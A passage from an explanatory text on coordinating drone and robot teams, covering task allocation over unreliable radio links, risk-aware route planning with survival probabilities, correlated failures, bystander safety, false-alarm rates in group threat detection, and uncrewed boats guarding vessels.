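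### When the radio splits the group

If a tall building cuts the radio link between four drones in the east of the district and four in the west, nothing changes at first, because the old claims still stand. When the time limit passes, each half treats the other four drones as lost, cancels their claims and bids for the whole district. Every block is then assigned to two drones, one in each half. Neither half learns which blocks the other has finished, so each searches blocks that the other has already covered. If the link never returns, eight drones may take nearly as long as four would.

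If the link returns, the halves compare lists and each block goes to the higher bidder. Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, warn that two vehicles heading for the same place may still collide, because they come back into radio range only as they get close and the group may replan too slowly.

Ponda and colleagues tested two remedies, both of which rely on a mission control centre. In the central version, the centre assigns every task to the nearest suitable vehicle at each replan. In the local version, it does this only once for each new task. In both versions, each group of vehicles that can hear one another then bids on the tasks its members have received. Ponda and colleagues compared both versions with no remedy in an indoor test with three quadrotors and three ground vehicles, whose radio range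 was a tenth of the longest distance across the area.

| | Tasks completed | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 22 | 111 |
| Central division of all tasks | 37 | 63 |
| Local division of new tasks | 34 | 72 |

In simulations with twelve vehicles, the three versions performed about equally once the radio range reached roughly 0.3 of that distance, because the network rarely split at that range. Both remedies need a centre that knows where every vehicle is, so they help when vehicles lose contact with one another but not when they lose contact with the centre.

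When a group without a central controller is split, each part can try to predict what the other will do. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), robots form a chain of radio relays from a base to a goal. If the chain breaks, each group plans routes for its own members and predicts the others' routes from what it knows about them. In *Epistemic Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Systems* (2023), each robot plans from its beliefs about the others, revises those beliefs when it observes something new, and travels back into contact when it needs to. In *CC-OPI* (2026), drones also coordinate implicitly during disruptions.

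Each half's predictions about the other fail when the two have different information. If the eastern drones find twenty people on a bridge, they will change their plan, but the western drones will keep predicting the old one.

### Six methods over a bad radio link

Even a group that never splits loses some messages. *Decentralized task allocation in lossy networks* (2019), by Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues, found that on a realistic network, the version of CBBA without synchronised rounds assigned the same task to several vehicles. This would not have happened with perfect communication.

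Lott and Honary's benchmark of September 2026 compares six methods when messages are lost. Four robots had to visit ten targets placed at random on a 19-by-19 grid. The 25 communication conditions were a perfect radio and eight levels of each of three kinds of message loss: independent, in bursts, and more likely with distance. The levels for independent and burst losses ran from 5% to 70%. The benchmark ran each method on the same 500 target layouts in every condition.

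In a separate test, Lott and Honary checked whether the robots could agree on a complete plan before they moved. They left out the single-task auction because it doesn't produce a complete plan. The robots exchanged messages for up to 500 rounds, and a plan counted as stable if it gave every target to exactly one robot and then stayed unchanged for more than ten rounds.

| Method | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Stable plans, perfect radio | Stable plans, 50% loss |
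|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task auction (CBAA) | 26.0 | 96.4 | – | – |
| CBBA without synchronised rounds (ACBBA) | 26.9 | 95.7 | 98 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Performance impact (PI) | 29.1 | 105.9 | 70 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Hybrid information and plan consensus (HIPC) | 25.1 | 67.0 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Replicated matching (DMCHBA) | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Evolving whole team plans (DGA) | 24.5 | 67.2 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

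The travel figures are averages over the 24 conditions with losses. Replicated matching scored perfectly in the planning test because every robot had the same positions for all the robots and targets, and so calculated the same plan. The simulated losses affected only negotiation messages, which replicated matching doesn't send. The test therefore doesn't show how the method performs when robots have different information. In the moving missions, where lost messages left robots with outdated information, the method made an average of 1.7 repeat visits to targets.

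Robots using HIPC also send messages, but they depend on them less. Each robot predicts what its teammates will choose and plans around that, then checks the prediction against their messages. It stops planning for teammates that it repeatedly predicts wrongly. In the planning test, all the robots started from the same information, so their predictions would often have been right even when a message went missing. That probably explains the result, but Lott and Honary didn't turn the predictions off to check.

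The methods that depend more on messages failed in different ways. At 50% message loss, ACBBA reached a complete plan without conflicts in 35 of 100 trials but kept it in only 9. DGA reached one in only 5. Its robots send whole team plans in pieces and can't use a plan until every piece arrives. If a plan took four messages and the robots didn't resend any, only one plan in sixteen would get through.

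In the moving missions, the longest route any robot travelled was still shortest under DGA. Robots in these missions don't need to agree on everything, because each needs only a sensible next target and can replan as it goes. DGA's longest route averaged 21.9 steps with a perfect radio and 24.4 steps, about 11% more, when 40% of messages were lost independently. Lost messages cause repeat visits rather than missed targets. PI had the most repeat visits, and its rank on total travel fell from third with a perfect radio to last with losses. A rescue service that wants a settled plan before take-off should therefore choose a different method from one that lets its drones replan in flight.

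The benchmark does not test the risk of collision or the loss of a robot. Collisions are untested because the simulation never loses the messages in which robots announce the grid cell they are about to enter. If half of these were lost at random, two robots heading for the same cell would both miss the other's warning a quarter of the time. Lost messages also send robots to the same target more often, where they most need the warnings. All four robots work throughout, so the results don't show how quickly each method would detect a robot's failure and recover from it.

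Drones can reduce the collision risk by avoiding each other without relying on radio messages. In Horaira's design, each drone senses nearby drones and stays within its own region, which doesn't overlap with theirs. This works even when the task assignments are wrong. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs. Horaira's proof that they cannot collide holds only while every drone has a safe region to move in, which some may not have in a dense crowd.

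### Sending only what has changed

Groups can also make better use of a bad link by sending fewer messages. In Lott and Honary's missions, CBAA sent 5.2 messages for every step the team moved, and replicated matching sent 2.1.

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues tried to reduce the message traffic between vehicles bidding for tasks. They first had the vehicles exchange bids on a common clock, but long rounds left vehicles idle and short rounds excluded some. Making every vehicle wait for all the others also failed, because one broken link could hold up the group. Their solution was to let each vehicle bid on its own schedule and pass on only new or relevant information. In a test with 35 tasks, eight vehicles sent 956 messages to settle the plan. When a new task appeared in a similar test, the vehicles assigned it with about 50 messages in under a tenth of a second.

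Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, go further. A robot starts a round of bidding only if one of four things happens:

- it has drawn up a new task list;
- its bid for its main task has changed by more than a set amount;
- it could beat a known winning bid by a set margin;
- too much time has passed since the last round.

The time limit in the last rule adapts. It becomes shorter when robots keep losing tasks to one another and longer when they don't.

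Aznar and colleagues simulated 20 robots rescuing victims who kept appearing in a circular area. They compared the event-triggered method with a version that used the same rules for carrying out tasks but bid at fixed intervals of at least 100 seconds. Over 50 runs, the event-triggered robots sent 27,853 messages and rescued 31,800 victims, while the fixed-interval robots sent 81,153 messages and rescued 32,807. Cutting messages by about two-thirds therefore reduced rescues by only about 3%. Standard CBBA sent 271,415 messages and rescued 21,756 victims, but it lacked the rules that let robots in the other two versions recover from failed actions, so the gap in rescues isn't due to messages alone.

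Sending fewer messages led to fewer rescues when there was a lot to do. With 500 victims at a time instead of 100, ordinary CBBA rescued about 23% more victims than the event-triggered version, though it sent more than 30 times as many messages. Aznar and colleagues also note that each lost message matters more when there are fewer of them. With 30% of messages lost, however, the event-triggered robots rescued as many victims as they did with none lost.

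In *From Raw Data to Shared 3D Semantics* (2026), robots likewise send a map update only when they find a new object, an object's estimated position or task status changes, or the structure of the scene around them changes.

Sending fewer messages also makes silence harder to interpret. If drones transmit only when something changes, a quiet drone may be flying steadily or may have crashed. The time limit used by Aznar and colleagues eventually forces a message, but it is longest in calm periods, so a group relying on it to detect crashes would detect them most slowly then. A safer design would send a short heartbeat message on a fixed schedule and use event-triggered messages only for bids and maps.

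## Planning routes when some vehicles may not return

Heartbeats and new rounds of bidding deal with a loss after it happens. If a planner has an estimate of how dangerous each stretch of the map is, it can also allow for losses before take-off by weighing the sites a drone might reach against the chance that the drone won't come back.

The usual mathematical version of this problem comes from *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The map has sites with links between them, and each link has a survival probability, the chance that a vehicle is still working at the end of it. A vehicle that fails on a link reaches no further sites. Each vehicle has a destination, often the base it started from, and its chance of getting there must not fall below a fixed floor, pₛ. The planner chooses the routes that

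maximise Σⱼ P(at least one vehicle reaches site j)

subject to P(vehicle k completes its route) ≥ pₛ for every vehicle k.

### Two drones and two sites

A base and two sites, X and Y, form a triangle, and a drone survives each link with probability 0.9. Two drones could fly the whole loop in opposite directions. Each drone reaches its first site with probability 0.9, its second with probability 0.81, and the base with probability 0.729. Since X is the first stop for one drone and the second stop for the other, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. The same is true of Y, so the drones reach 2 × 0.981 = 1.962 sites on average.

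Alternatively, each drone could visit one site and fly straight back. The drones then reach 1.8 sites on average, and each returns with probability 0.81. If each drone must have at least a 0.75 probability of returning, the loop is ruled out and the two short trips are the best plan. On average, the short trips reach 0.162 fewer sites than the loops and bring 0.162 more drones home.

On a bigger map, planners use logarithms to turn the minimum survival probability into an allowance that each link uses up, like fuel. A link with a survival probability of 0.9 uses 0.105 units (the negative natural logarithm of 0.9), and a minimum of 0.75 gives each drone 0.288 units, enough for two such links but not three.

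The order of the stops also matters. In *Robotic Adversarial Coverage of Known Environments*, Yehoshua, Agmon and Kaminka (2015) give the example of a robot that has to cover a two-by-two grid, starting from a safe square. The two adjacent squares stop the robot with probability 0.1 and 0.2, and the diagonally opposite square with probability 0.5. If the robot goes round the grid, starting with the 0.1 square, it covers 2.71 squares on average. If it instead returns from the 0.1 square through the safe square to the 0.2 square, and leaves the 0.5 square until last, it covers 2.98. Its chance of covering all four squares is 0.36 on either route.

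These sums count a site as soon as a drone reaches it, which is correct if the drone transmits its pictures immediately. If the pictures stay on board until it lands, the two loops deliver pictures of 1.85 sites on average, compared with 1.62 for the two short trips. *PRoID* (2026) describes a rule for this situation. The robot estimates how fast it would deliver information if it went home now and if it explored one more area first, multiplies each rate by its chance of surviving until delivery, and compares the results.

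### Adding one route at a time

Jorgensen and colleagues apply the greedy method to whole routes. They plan the best route for one drone, reduce the value of each site in proportion to the chance that this drone reaches it, then plan the next drone's route with the reduced values. In the example, with a floor of 0.75, the first drone flies to X and adds 0.9 sites on average. X is now worth only 0.1, so the second drone flies to Y and adds another 0.9. A third and a fourth drone would add 0.09 each, and a fifth only 0.009.

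This works well because of diminishing returns. Adding all K routes of the best possible plan to those already chosen would close the whole gap between the current total and the best one. With diminishing returns, those K routes together add no more than the sum of what each would add alone, so at least one of them would close at least 1/K of the gap. The planner picks the route that adds most, so each pick closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap. After K drones, at most 37% of the original gap is left, which guarantees at least 63% of the best total.

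Two shortcuts lower this figure. Finding the best single route is itself NP-hard, so the planner may settle for one worth at least 1/λ of the best. It also ignores the order of the stops while it searches, and credits the drone with its best possible chance of reaching each site. The floor limits this second error, because a drone with an 80% chance of getting home has at least an 80% chance of reaching every site on the way. With both shortcuts, Jorgensen and colleagues proved that the plan achieves at least

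1 − e^(−pₛ/λ)

of the best total. For a floor of 0.8, this is 55% with an exact route planner and 41% with λ = 1.5.

The simulated teams did far better than that. In one test, 25 robots flew through a storm to check the condition of 225 sites, with survival probabilities based on weather radar, a floor of 0.8 and λ = 1.5. The team achieved 95.8% of the greatest possible reduction in uncertainty about the sites. Planning for 25 robots and 900 sites took about an hour on one eight-core computer.

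The drones can also plan this way without a central computer. They bid in rounds, and in each round the drone whose route adds the most keeps that route.

The floor on each robot's return probability can also change during the mission. With 25 robots and a floor of 0.8, the expected number of returning robots is at least 20. If three fail early, the other 22 each need a return probability of about 0.91 to keep the expected number at 20, so the planner raises the floor and gives them safer routes. In 20 simulated missions, fewer than 20 robots returned 45% of the time with fixed routes and 15% of the time with replanning. The replanned teams collected 93% as much reward as the teams with fixed routes. If the planner wrongly treats a silent robot as failed, the others start back sooner and visit fewer sites, but the mistake doesn't cause any robot losses.

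### A menu of plans

With a fixed floor, the person in charge can't see what a slightly lower one would gain. Simon et al. (2025), in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment*, remove the floor and look for every plan that no other plan beats on both expected reward and expected survivors. A person then chooses from the list, which has six plans for the two drones.

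| Plan | Average sites reached | Average drones returning |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the base | 0 | 2 |
| One visits one site, the other stays | 0.9 | 1.81 |
| One flies the loop, the other stays | 1.71 | 1.729 |
| Each visits a different site | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| One flies the loop, the other visits the loop's last site | 1.881 | 1.539 |
| Both fly the loop in opposite directions | 1.962 | 1.458 |

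A single drone on the loop reaches almost as many sites as two drones on short trips and loses fewer drones on average. The floor on return probability rules out this plan because the drone has only a 0.729 chance of returning. Jorgensen and colleagues want the floor to spread risk fairly as well as limit total losses. Simon et al. are willing to let one uncrewed robot take much more risk than another.

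A third approach is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score for each lost drone. In the example, both drones should fly the loop if the penalty is below about 0.93 of a site, only one should fly it if the penalty is between about 0.93 and 6.3 sites, and neither should take off if it is higher. No penalty makes the two short trips the best plan, although a floor of 0.75 selects them. Researchers use both penalties and limits. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) compares its own method with one planner that penalises risk and another that caps it.

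In one of Simon et al.'s simulated missions, three robots photograph the galleries of an art museum, where the staircase stops a robot one time in five. In a low-risk plan, one robot tours the ground floor and the other two stay outside. In a high-risk plan, each of the three covers most of the ground floor, so that one survivor is enough, and one of them also goes upstairs. Calculating the set of plans took four minutes on a desktop computer. The method imitates the way ants find good trails, and it can miss some of the best plans.

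When robots differ in value, it may make sense to share risk unequally. Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, give each robot a value and have it multiply a teammate's gains by the ratio of the teammate's value to its own. A robot with a value of 1 will accept a detour that lowers its own score by one point if a teammate with a value of 4 gains more than a quarter of a point. In simulations, this shifted risk towards the less valuable robots while the team covered about as much of the map. The values need to be set carefully because they also multiply each robot's own penalty for danger. In the team's total, the same danger counts 16 times as much for a robot with a value of 4 as for one with a value of 1.

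Jorgensen and colleagues set a different minimum survival probability for each type of robot, from 0.30 for those with the poorest sensors to 0.90 for those with the best. In a simulation with 20 robots, the best mix of types had an expected reward 86% higher than the best team of a single type.

### Following a target through unknown danger

A drone that is following a drifting boat can't choose its sites in advance, and it may not know where the danger is. Li and colleagues planned for failures under these conditions, with drones that follow moving targets through zones that can disable their sensors or radios. When m of the M drones are out of action, the planner sets each of its weights, such as the weight on tracking accuracy, to

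w = w_risky − (m/M)(w_risky − w_safe).

If one drone in four has failed, the team moves a quarter of the way from its boldest settings to its most cautious. After a temporary failure, the whole team uses the most cautious settings for ten time steps. A drone that has permanently lost its radio stops tracking and circles the danger zone so the others can see where it is.

The operator chooses how high a chance to accept that a drone's next position lies inside a known danger zone. Li and colleagues tested limits of 5%, 2% and 1% in simulations with three danger zones. The drone team at 5% suffered too many failures to finish, the team at 2% lasted until after step 400, and only the team at 1% got past all three zones. Small drones following ground robots also adapted to failures in laboratory tests.

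This setting limits risk one step at a time, not over the whole mission as the floor does. The planner may exceed this setting's limit, but doing so lowers its score.

### Losses that come together

The calculation for the two loops multiplied 0.1 by 0.19, which is correct only if the drones fail independently. Jorgensen and colleagues and Simon et al. both make this assumption. But a squall or a fault in shared software could bring down both drones. In the extreme case, the two drones always fail on the same leg, so either both reach their first sites or neither does. The loops then reach 1.8 sites on average, the same as the short trips, so the extra risk brings no benefit.

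The chance of losing both drones on the loops rises from 7% to 27%, but the floor doesn't reflect this because each drone's own chance of returning hasn't changed. Larger teams have the same problem. For 25 robots with an average return probability of 0.85 and none above 0.89, Jorgensen and colleagues prove that the chance of 15 or fewer returning is below 4.4% if losses are independent. If a single storm determined whether all 25 returned, there would be a 15% chance that none did.

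*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a fleet of orbital repair robots that is available 99.95% of the time drops below 99.9% if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that stops all the robots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured shared failures in software agents rather than vehicles. Two agents running on the same AI model failed together on 36.3% of missions, against the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using models from different companies weakened the link but did not remove it. A second drone with the same software may therefore be a poor backup for the first.

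### Where the probabilities come from

*CHORAL* (2026) calculates survival probabilities from an accident rate for each type of robot and terrain, so a robot's chance of survival falls with distance. At 0.053 accidents per kilometre, a 2-kilometre link has a survival probability of about 0.9. A rescue service will rarely have flown enough drones through smoke to know this rate. Simon et al. chose their probabilities by hand. Jorgensen and colleagues based theirs on radar images of a storm and, for a team of ocean-monitoring robots, on piracy reports.

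Small errors in the estimated survival probabilities can matter. If the links in the example actually have a survival probability of 0.85, a drone on a short trip returns with probability 0.72. This is below the floor of 0.75, but the plan would still appear to meet it.

A team can also start with no knowledge of where the dangers are and learn from its losses. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (2025) gives every square of the map a 50% starting chance of being dangerous, then updates the estimates as robots fail or survive on repeated trips. If a dangerous square stops 40% of the robots that enter it, one safe crossing lowers the estimate to 37.5%. If a robot disappears on a route through two untested squares, the estimate for each rises to 72%, because nobody knows which one stopped it. This method loses robots, so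 it suits cheap ones.

### A danger that reacts

Yehoshua and colleagues call their problem "adversarial", but its threats have fixed positions and probabilities that the robot knows in advance. Simon et al. also give the museum's security guards a fixed chance of catching a robot, whereas a real guard who had seen a robot use the same stairs twice might wait for it there.

Shi, Zhou and Tokekar (2020), in *Robust Multiple-Path Orienteering Problem*, plan routes for the worst case, against an opponent who knows every route and can remove a set number of robots. A robot's findings count only if it survives. If the opponent can remove one of the two drones in the example, the surviving drone covers both sites when the drones fly loops, but only one site when they make short trips. Planning for an attack can therefore favour a plan that the survival floor forbids. If the opponent can remove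 two robots from a larger team, the method gives two robots the most valuable individual routes, even where these overlap, and then spreads the others over new ground. Shi and colleagues also recommend this approach when nobody knows the odds of failure.

Even a cautious route becomes predictable if the drones fly it every day. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) models a delivery as a game between a route planner and an opponent who can block a limited number of links. Suppose a medical drone can reach a clinic in 4 minutes by a northern route or 6 by a southern one, and thieves can force a detour that adds 10 minutes to one route. If the drone always flies north, the thieves wait there and the trip takes 14 minutes. If it picks between the routes at random with equal probability, the trip averages 10 minutes whichever route they watch.

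Černý and colleagues could calculate such random plans on realistic maps within seconds to a few minutes. Fixed routes did badly in their tests, including those designed for the worst case. The random plans did much worse in some tests when the planner underestimated how many links the opponent could block.

### Who sets the floor, and who is underneath

Jorgensen and colleagues let whoever runs the mission set the minimum survival probability, and Simon et al. let that person choose from a set of options. Leaving the decision to that person is reasonable if only the drones are at risk, because their owner can judge what they are worth, but not if a falling drone could hit someone, because the owner can't accept that risk on other people's behalf.

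Aviation safety targets are far stricter than a floor of 0.75. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) allow fewer than one uncontrolled crash per ten million flight hours for a search-and-rescue mission over a thinly populated area (*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*). Even there, an out-of-control drone can stray into airspace that other aircraft use. On half-hour flights, a floor of 0.75 permits one loss every two flight hours. If every loss were an uncontrolled crash, that would be five million times the limit.

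When people are at risk, it matters where a drone comes down. A planner that counts only drones rates two routes home equally if both have a survival probability of 0.9, even if one follows the river and the other crosses a school full of evacuees. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) estimates the danger to pedestrians and people in vehicles, partly from how many people are below the route, and treats efficiency and safety as the concerns of two separate decision-makers. *PRREACH* (2025) describes a controller that changes a drone's flight as little as possible while keeping the risk to people below a set limit. In an example over Philadelphia, the controller cut the estimated risk from 0.79 to 0.61, but the drone ended farther from its target.

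The danger to bystanders also grows with the number of drones. If ten drones each have a return probability of 0.81, they all meet a floor of 0.75, yet almost two of them fail on average. Each extra drone adds less value at the sites than the one before, but adds its full risk to the people below. A limit on the whole team's risk therefore works better here than a floor for each drone. Jorgensen and Pavone (2019), in *The Matroid Team Surviving Orienteers Problem and its Variants*, show how to plan with limits on the team's combined risk, its traffic through an area and its mix of robots. Their simpler method guarantees at least pₛ/(pₛ + λ) of the best total, where pₛ is the floor and λ is 1 for an exact route planner. With a floor of 0.8 and an exact planner, the guarantee is 44%.

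Protecting people can mean giving up a drone. Over the flooded district, a drone with a failing battery might have a 50% chance of getting home across the rooftops, where it could fall on people, and no chance if it ditches in the river. A planner that optimizes only for the drone's survival will choose the rooftops, so the limit on harm to people has to be a separate rule that takes priority over the survival floor.

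## Detecting a threat together and reacting to it

A route planned before take-off depends on estimates of where the danger is, and a drone may see something on the way that changes them. Suppose a camera drone over the flooded district picks up a bright patch on a petrol station roof in its heat image. The patch could be the start of a fire or a sheet of metal in the sun. The alarm then goes through five steps, and a person can intervene at each one.

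| Step | What the drones do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The heat camera records a hot patch | Choose the sensors and how often they check, before take-off |
| Classification | Software estimates the probability that the patch is a fire | Set the probability that triggers an alarm, or look at the picture |
| Shared report | The drone broadcasts what it saw, where, when and how sure it is | Confirm or dismiss the report |
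| New task | The group adds a task, such as a look from the other side, and bids for it | Approve, cancel or add tasks |
| Changed plan | The drones lower the survival probabilities near the station, replan routes and reassign blocks | Veto the new routes or recall the group |

An early error, such as a false report, carries through to the later steps unless the operator dismisses it as it arrives. An operator who first notices the problem when several drones turn away from the petrol station has to work backwards to find the cause, and may not have time to veto the response.

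### How often an alarm is wrong

Suppose each of 20 drones checks its surroundings once a minute, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one drone raises a false alarm in a given minute is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the group raises about 12 false alarms an hour in total. If the group reacts only when at least three drones raise an alarm in the same minute, the chance of a false reaction falls to about 0.1% per minute, or about one every 17 hours.

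As with losses, these figures hold only if the drones fail independently. If all 20 run the same classifier and look at the same sheet of hot metal, the chance of a false reaction stays near 1%, no matter how many alarms the group requires.

How often an alarm is correct depends on how common threats are as well as on how good the classifier is. Suppose one in 1,000 contacts (anything the sensors pick up and the software has to judge) is hostile. The classifier detects 95% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and 95 of those set off an alarm. The 99,900 harmless contacts set off another 999. So 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

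As with the choice between replacing a silent drone and waiting for it, whether 9% is enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. If a needless reaction costs F and failing to react to a real threat costs M, a group should react when the probability p satisfies

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If there is a 9% chance that the threat is real, reacting is justified only when missing a real threat would be more than about 10.5 times as bad as reacting needlessly. Sending a second drone past the petrol station uses a minute of battery, so it is easily justified, but grounding the rescue helicopters might not be.

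### What a vote costs

Suppose three drones look at the same contact, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before. The group can react to any one alarm, or wait for two or all three. In the last column of the table, a tenth of each drone's false alarms come from something that fools all three at once, like the hot metal.

| Alarms needed | Real threats caught | Harmless contacts flagged | Chance that a reaction is justified, independent errors | Same, with a tenth of false alarms shared |
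|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone looking alone | 95% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% | 77% | 44% |
| All three | 86% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 46% |

If the drones' errors are independent, reacting when two out of three raise an alarm catches more real threats and flags fewer harmless contacts than relying on a single drone. Requiring all three alarms makes a false reaction very unlikely but misses one real threat in seven. If the drones share even a tenth of their false alarms, requiring all three adds almost no confidence and still misses those threats.

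Votes also take time, because every voter needs a view of the contact. A drone 600 metres from the petrol station, flying at 15 metres per second, arrives after 40 seconds, and a real fire keeps growing in the meantime. If only two drones can reach a position with a view, a rule that requires three alarms can never trigger a reaction. If smoke cuts each drone's detection rate to 60%, a group of three reacts to 65% of real threats when it requires two alarms, but only 22% when it requires three.

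A group can reduce these problems by matching its reaction to the evidence. After one alarm, the drones could keep clear of the roof and send another camera, since both actions are easy to undo. After a second independent alarm, they could bring in the operator, whose approval they would need before issuing an evacuation warning.

Counting votes also discards information. If two drones raise an alarm and the third has a clear view and sees nothing, the chance of a real threat is 31%, compared with 99.9% if all three raise an alarm. The two-out-of-three rule treats these cases alike. Combining probabilities instead gives a clear view from 30 metres more weight than a blurred one from 300, but this only works if each drone's stated confidence is reliable.

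Adding more drones does not correct an error that all of them share. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, make this point about repeated runs of one language model. They compare the runs to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives readings that agree closely but are all too heavy. At the petrol station, a gas sensor would be a better second check than another heat camera with the same software, because sunlight on metal can mislead a heat camera but does not produce smoke.

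### When one drone's reaction becomes another's evidence

After one alarm about a contact, the chance of a real threat is 9%, and a second independent alarm raises it to 90%. Suppose drone B receives A's alarm directly, and then again from C, which passes it on without naming its origin. B counts two alarms and arrives at 90%, although the right figure is still 9%. A third copy would take B to 99.9%.

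Drones can mislead one another in this way without sending any messages. If A turns away from the petrol station and B treats a neighbour's turn as a sign of danger, B may turn away because of a faint reading that it would otherwise have ignored. C then sees two drones retreat and follows them with no reading of its own, so on the laptop it looks as if three drones have found a fire.

Each report should include the time, which drone made the observation, and whether the observation came from that drone's own sensor. Every drone can then count each observation once, even if it arrives by several routes. A drone that reacts to a neighbour's movements should report this as a reaction, not a detection. These measures don't stop a drone that deliberately sends false reports, which the next section covers.

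A team that learns where the hazards are from its losses treats each missing drone as a sign of a hazard. Otte and Sofge, in *Path Planning for Information Gathering with Lethal Hazards and No Communication*, point out that both losses and safe returns can mislead, because a drone can break down for unrelated reasons or pass a hazard unharmed.

Suppose a route has a 10% chance of containing a hazard that destroys 80% of the drones that meet it, and drones break down on 5% of flights along such a route. If a drone fails to return, the chance of a hazard rises from 10% to 64%. If it returns, the chance falls to 2%. With drones that break down on 20% of flights, a loss raises the chance only to 32%. A group that doesn't know its own breakdown rate can't tell how much a missing drone should raise its estimate of the hazard.

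### Robot boats that guard a ship

In *Model-predictive asset guarding by team of autonomous surface vehicles* (2015), Raboin, Švec and colleagues simulated every step from observation to reaction. A team of uncrewed boats guarded a stationary vessel in water used by civilian boats and a few intruders. Five boats faced three intruders in open water, and three boats faced two intruders where land limited the directions of approach.

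*Model-Predictive Strategy Generation for Multi-Agent Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Raboin, 2015) describes three kinds of task. A boat could guard a position near the vessel, approach a passing boat to observe it, or delay an intruder by getting in its way so that it had to slow down or turn. The team gave each passing boat a 5% starting probability of being an intruder and updated it from observations made within 50 metres. By the study's formula, recognising an intruder took about three seconds from 30 metres and about six seconds from 40 metres.

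An alert followed when the probability passed 60%. *Developing Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (Gupta, 2013) describes an earlier version in which the software then automatically changed the observation task into a delay task, without needing human approval. A person could have been involved in that decision, but this would have used up some of the time the boats were trying to gain.

The boats divided the work by exchanging tasks rather than by bidding. Every second, each boat considered giving one of its tasks to a teammate or sharing a delay task with a teammate. For each option, it simulated the next five seconds under several guesses about which boats were intruders and where they were, then chose the option with the longest expected delay. The boats shared their observations as well as their task lists, so each could judge the evidence for itself.

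Raboin and colleagues measured performance as the time between the alert and the first intruder's arrival at the vessel. In open water the median was 19.0 seconds for boats that used the simulations, 10.1 seconds for boats that exchanged tasks by simple rules without them, and 9.0 seconds for boats that stayed at their posts until they had identified an intruder. Compared with staying at their posts, using the simulations increased the delay by 110% in open water and by 68% near land. In Gupta's account the gains were 67% and 84%, so the simulations helped in both versions, but how much depended on the details.

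The boats did worse when they expected the wrong behaviour from an intruder. Boats that had planned for aggressive intruders delayed timid ones by a median of 10.2 seconds, slightly less than the 10.6 seconds for boats following simple rules. Boats that picked one of three intruder models at random for each simulation beat the simple rules in every test. This approach suits a group that does not know its opponent, although Raboin notes that none of the simulated intruders was the worst possible one.

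Radio loss reduced the benefit of planning together. When each link had a 50% chance of failing in any second, the mean delay in open water fell from 19.2 to 14.2 seconds. Gupta reports a harsher test, in which the links were almost never open. The planning boats then achieved a delay of 7.9 seconds, compared with 8.7 seconds for boats that waited at their posts.

The study shows how a team can share out the work once it can recognise an intruder, but it hardly tests false alarms. A harmless boat's estimated probability of being an intruder started at about 5% and drifted towards zero, and random error would have had to exceed five times its standard deviation to push it over the 60% threshold. No fishing boat in the simulation could keep looking like an intruder under close observation. The measure of success also did not count civilians whom the boats blocked by mistake, because Raboin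 left the consequences of false alarms to the people who would respond to the alert.

Raboin calls the 5% starting probability arbitrary, but in real use it would matter a great deal. A single alarm from the classifier in the earlier example would be right 83% of the time if one boat in 20 were an intruder, which passes the 60% threshold, but only 9% of the time if one boat in 1,000 were. A team that kept the 5% setting in waters with so few intruders would obstruct about ten harmless boats for every intruder.

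Guarding teams also exist outside simulations. *Dynamic Guarding of Marine Assets* describes a fleet of robotic kayaks that circles an area such as a dive site or a fragile ecosystem and forms a barrier when a threatening boat approaches. An operator sets and monitors parameters such as the spacing between the kayaks. In *Autonomous Escort with an Unmanned Surface Vessel Using Model Predictive Control*, Lagerstedt and Small (2026) developed an escort controller for a single uncrewed boat and tried it on real hardware.

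### When two groups guard against each other

Suppose two countries each station a group of uncrewed boats around a survey ship in disputed water. Both groups are there only to defend, and both investigate any boat that comes near. A boat from group A approaches one from group B to identify it. B's software treats the approach as a sign of hostility and sends two boats. A's software responds to those two by sending four. After two more moves the response has grown to 16 boats, although neither side intended an attack and both classifiers worked as designed.

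When A approaches an opponent, B, and B reacts, A treats the reaction as fresh evidence about B's intentions, even though A's own approach caused it. Drones made a similar error when they mistook a neighbour's retreat for a detection. Labelled reports can prevent this error within a group, but opponents don't share such reports.

Whether the number of boats grows depends on how both groups react. If A sends two boats for every one it sees approaching and B does the same, each full exchange multiplies the boats by four. If B sends only two for every five, each exchange multiplies them by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the confrontation dies down even though A hasn't changed its rule. Real groups wouldn't react in such fixed ratios, but the example shows why restraint on one side can sometimes be enough to stop the escalation.

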